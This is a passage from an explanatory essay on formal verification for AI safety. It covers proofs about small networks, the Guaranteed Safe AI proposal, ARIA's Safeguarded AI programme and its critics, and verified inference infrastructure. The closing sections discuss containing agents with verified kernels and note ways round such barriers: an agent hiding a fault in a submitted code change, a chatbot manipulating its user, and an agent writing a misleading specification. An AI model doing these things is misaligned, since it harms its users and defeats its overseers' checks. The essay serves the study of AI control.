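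Suppose the list is 9, 30, 12, 50, and the score for 50 is at least 5 higher than the score for any other number. Each of the others then gets at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the weight that 50 gets. Together they get at most about 2%, so the network outputs 50 if copying works well enough. The same argument covers every list with a large enough gap in scores, so there is no need to run the network on each one.

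One of the researchers' proofs makes this precise by using only three numbers at a time: the largest in the list, the last (which affects the scores), and one competitor. Because the weights form an average, a mixture of different competitors can't be worse than the worst single competitor repeated. This leaves about 64³ (262,144) combinations, however long the list is. The guaranteed accuracy was still above 90%.

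To shorten the proofs further, the researchers replaced the network's tables of numbers with simpler approximations. A table of scores might be mostly a smooth increase from small numbers to large ones, plus some irregular noise. The proof can describe the increase briefly, but it has to use a worst-case bound for the noise. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. However, the shortest proofs guaranteed much lower performance than the networks actually achieved.

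The noise is a serious obstacle for larger networks. Suppose a calculation adds 64 leftover errors, each of size 0.1 and as likely to be positive as negative. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.8. Without information about their signs, a proof must allow for 6.4, eight times as much. If three successive stages each made the bound eight times too pessimistic, the final bound would be 512 times too large. The researchers called the compounding of such structureless errors a key challenge.

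These computer-assisted proofs combined arguments on paper with calculations and were not checked by a proof kernel. More work could probably fix that. The errors are harder to fix, because a large network might contain a lot of noise that has no short description.

Later work used such proofs to test explanations of how networks work. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee of accuracy from previously published explanations alone. Using their own explanation, they proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained.

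So a proof can show that an explanation leaves out something important, which interpretability researchers otherwise find hard to measure. But the new proof ran only three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs. In both projects, the researchers also knew the correct answer to every question in advance, whereas alignment researchers don't have such answers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the bet on better tools

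*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes building the missing tools. A system would need a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. As in Milner's design, the system that writes the proof doesn't need to be trustworthy.

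Take a controller that keeps the frequency of an electricity grid close to its target. Let d be the deviation in hertz, and suppose the world model is

next d = d/2 + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1,

where w is the effect of changes in demand. The specification is that d always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If d is in this range now, then d/2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, so the next d is between −0.35 and 0.35. The deviation therefore never leaves the permitted range. The proof is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof, and it is easy to check even if an AI system had to search for a long time to find the controller.

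However, it holds only if w never exceeds 0.1. If a power station fails and w is 0.4, d can go from 0.5 to 0.65. The proof is correct but the world model is wrong, the same kind of mistake as Bentley's.

The British research funder ARIA adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. In early 2024, the original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in important industries. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

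The programme later dropped the part devoted to machine learning shortly before applications closed, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the director at the time explained that he had expected to select no team, because general AI models were likely to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director.

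In the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools instead. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

The new plan starts from proof assistants, but according to the plan they are badly suited to AI agents because their designers had human users in mind. It describes a database that many agents could use at once. An agent could require a proof before the database stores a new fact, and adding a fact would not require rechecking everything. Agents could also search for certificates, such as the invariant for the grid, in systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which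 most business databases still use.

Ammann also thinks that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and question specifications, for example by showing them unexpected cases a specification allows. A specification might limit how much the AI system's actions may raise the probability of some harm, compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to choose the harm and the limit, and the thesis treats this partly as a problem of combining the preferences of the people affected.

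Another of its open questions casts doubt on the hope that verification could replace alignment. Ammann writes that AI agents can be useful in formal methods without being trusted blindly, but that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. For instance, an agent that writes a misleading specification can do damage that no proof checker will detect.

We can't yet tell from the programme whether Guaranteed Safe AI is feasible. When ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper plan, it cited the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for international agreement, not a failed technical test. But the move to cybersecurity also took the programme towards problems that people already know how to write specifications for.

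### What would the theorem be?

Critics think the proposal underestimates this problem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the models that structural engineers rely on every day to estimate the forces on a bridge. Both describe the physical world mathematically, but Guaranteed Safe AI goes much further by adding a formal definition of safety and aiming for strong proofs about it. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will carry 40 tonnes and add a margin for error, but that is very different from proving that nobody will come to harm on the bridge.

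*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a biological example. Scientists had recently discovered something that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, and they had little idea what it does. A proof that a new substance is safe would need a world model that includes such things and, according to the talk, quantum chemistry as well. The gaps in a world model are worst where safety is most uncertain, because nobody knows what to add.

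Supporters have several replies. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving was good, and AI now writes proofs in enormous quantities, as Smith reported for the 123 open-source libraries. But the resulting applications have mostly been to software, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer an objection about what to prove.

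A better reply is that nobody needs to formalise all of human values. The grid controller needs a limit on frequency, and a drug-dispensing machine needs a maximum dose. Many harmful actions would break a simple rule like these. Supporters add that partial guarantees are worth having because a powerful AI system may find any weakness that a proof hasn't excluded.

This works best for systems with a narrow job. People use general AI models because the models can help with things nobody listed beforehand, such as advice about a divorce or a plan for a small business. A simple rule can stop the model from transferring the user's money, but it can't distinguish honest advice from advice that slowly makes the user dependent on the model. For such behaviour, alignment is in a worse position than verification was when work on seL4 and CompCert began. Refinement and the formal meaning of programs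 were already old ideas by then, and researchers roughly agreed on what a correct compiler was.

Researchers may not need a perfect specification before they build tools. The seL4 team corrected its specifications while working on the proof, and alignment researchers might be able to do the same by trying to formalise small parts of the problem. But they would still need some way to recognise a wrong specification, and in alignment people often disagree about the right answer in a particular case even after they have seen it.

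### Proofs about the software around a model

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but objects to treating such software as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ordinary programs, verified or not, are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using models that nobody can verify in the same way.

We can still prove a lot about the software that runs those models. Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), aims to verify the software that answers users' requests to a language model. ARIA funds it through a call whose premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The goal is refinement, as it was for seL4. A simple mathematical function describes what the model should calculate, and the fast software must give results that the function allows.

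Software that runs language models can gain speed by processing several customers' requests together on one graphics processor and by reusing stored calculations when two requests begin with the same text. A mistake in this software could show one customer another customer's data. A confidentiality theorem like the one about Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine could rule out such leaks.

Even here the specification needs care, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to −10¹⁶. Processing requests together can change the order of additions, so a specification has to allow some differences in results without allowing wrong answers. This is difficult but familiar, since Harrison's work on floating-point arithmetic in the 1990s also dealt with rounding.

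The trusted base is another familiar problem. *TorchLean* can use fast code for graphics processors, but that code is an outside component that hasn't been proved correct. A theorem about a network in Lean therefore doesn't automatically apply to the calculation the graphics processor carries out.

One project, muInference, already runs a small language-model system on the verified seL4 microkernel, using an ordinary processor. *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* describes a trial in which the system was so restricted that other programs couldn't easily read its output. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes something similar on a larger scale, with as few features as possible and formal methods for the most critical components. Such centres would have limited outside connections and software that rarely changes, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency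 response and pilot projects.

Verified infrastructure can limit what a badly aligned model is able to do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda, gives the examples of keeping an AI agent within approved systems and limiting the data it can send out. It acknowledges that formal verification can't eliminate all the risks. seL4 provides some practical evidence that such barriers hold. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with a crew.

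But a barrier can only stop what its rules forbid. Suppose an agent may submit changes to a company's software but may not use the internet. A verified operating-system kernel can ensure that the agent never opens a connection. But if the agent hides a fault in a change it submits, a kernel that is working correctly will let the change through. Nor will the kernel stop a chatbot from persuading its user to do something foolish, because the chatbot has to be allowed to send the user text.

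Formal-methods experts have also begun to consider this narrower use. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed some of them for a report published in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about the report, the question was whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. An expert could answer yes and still think that nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that a model running on it has good values.
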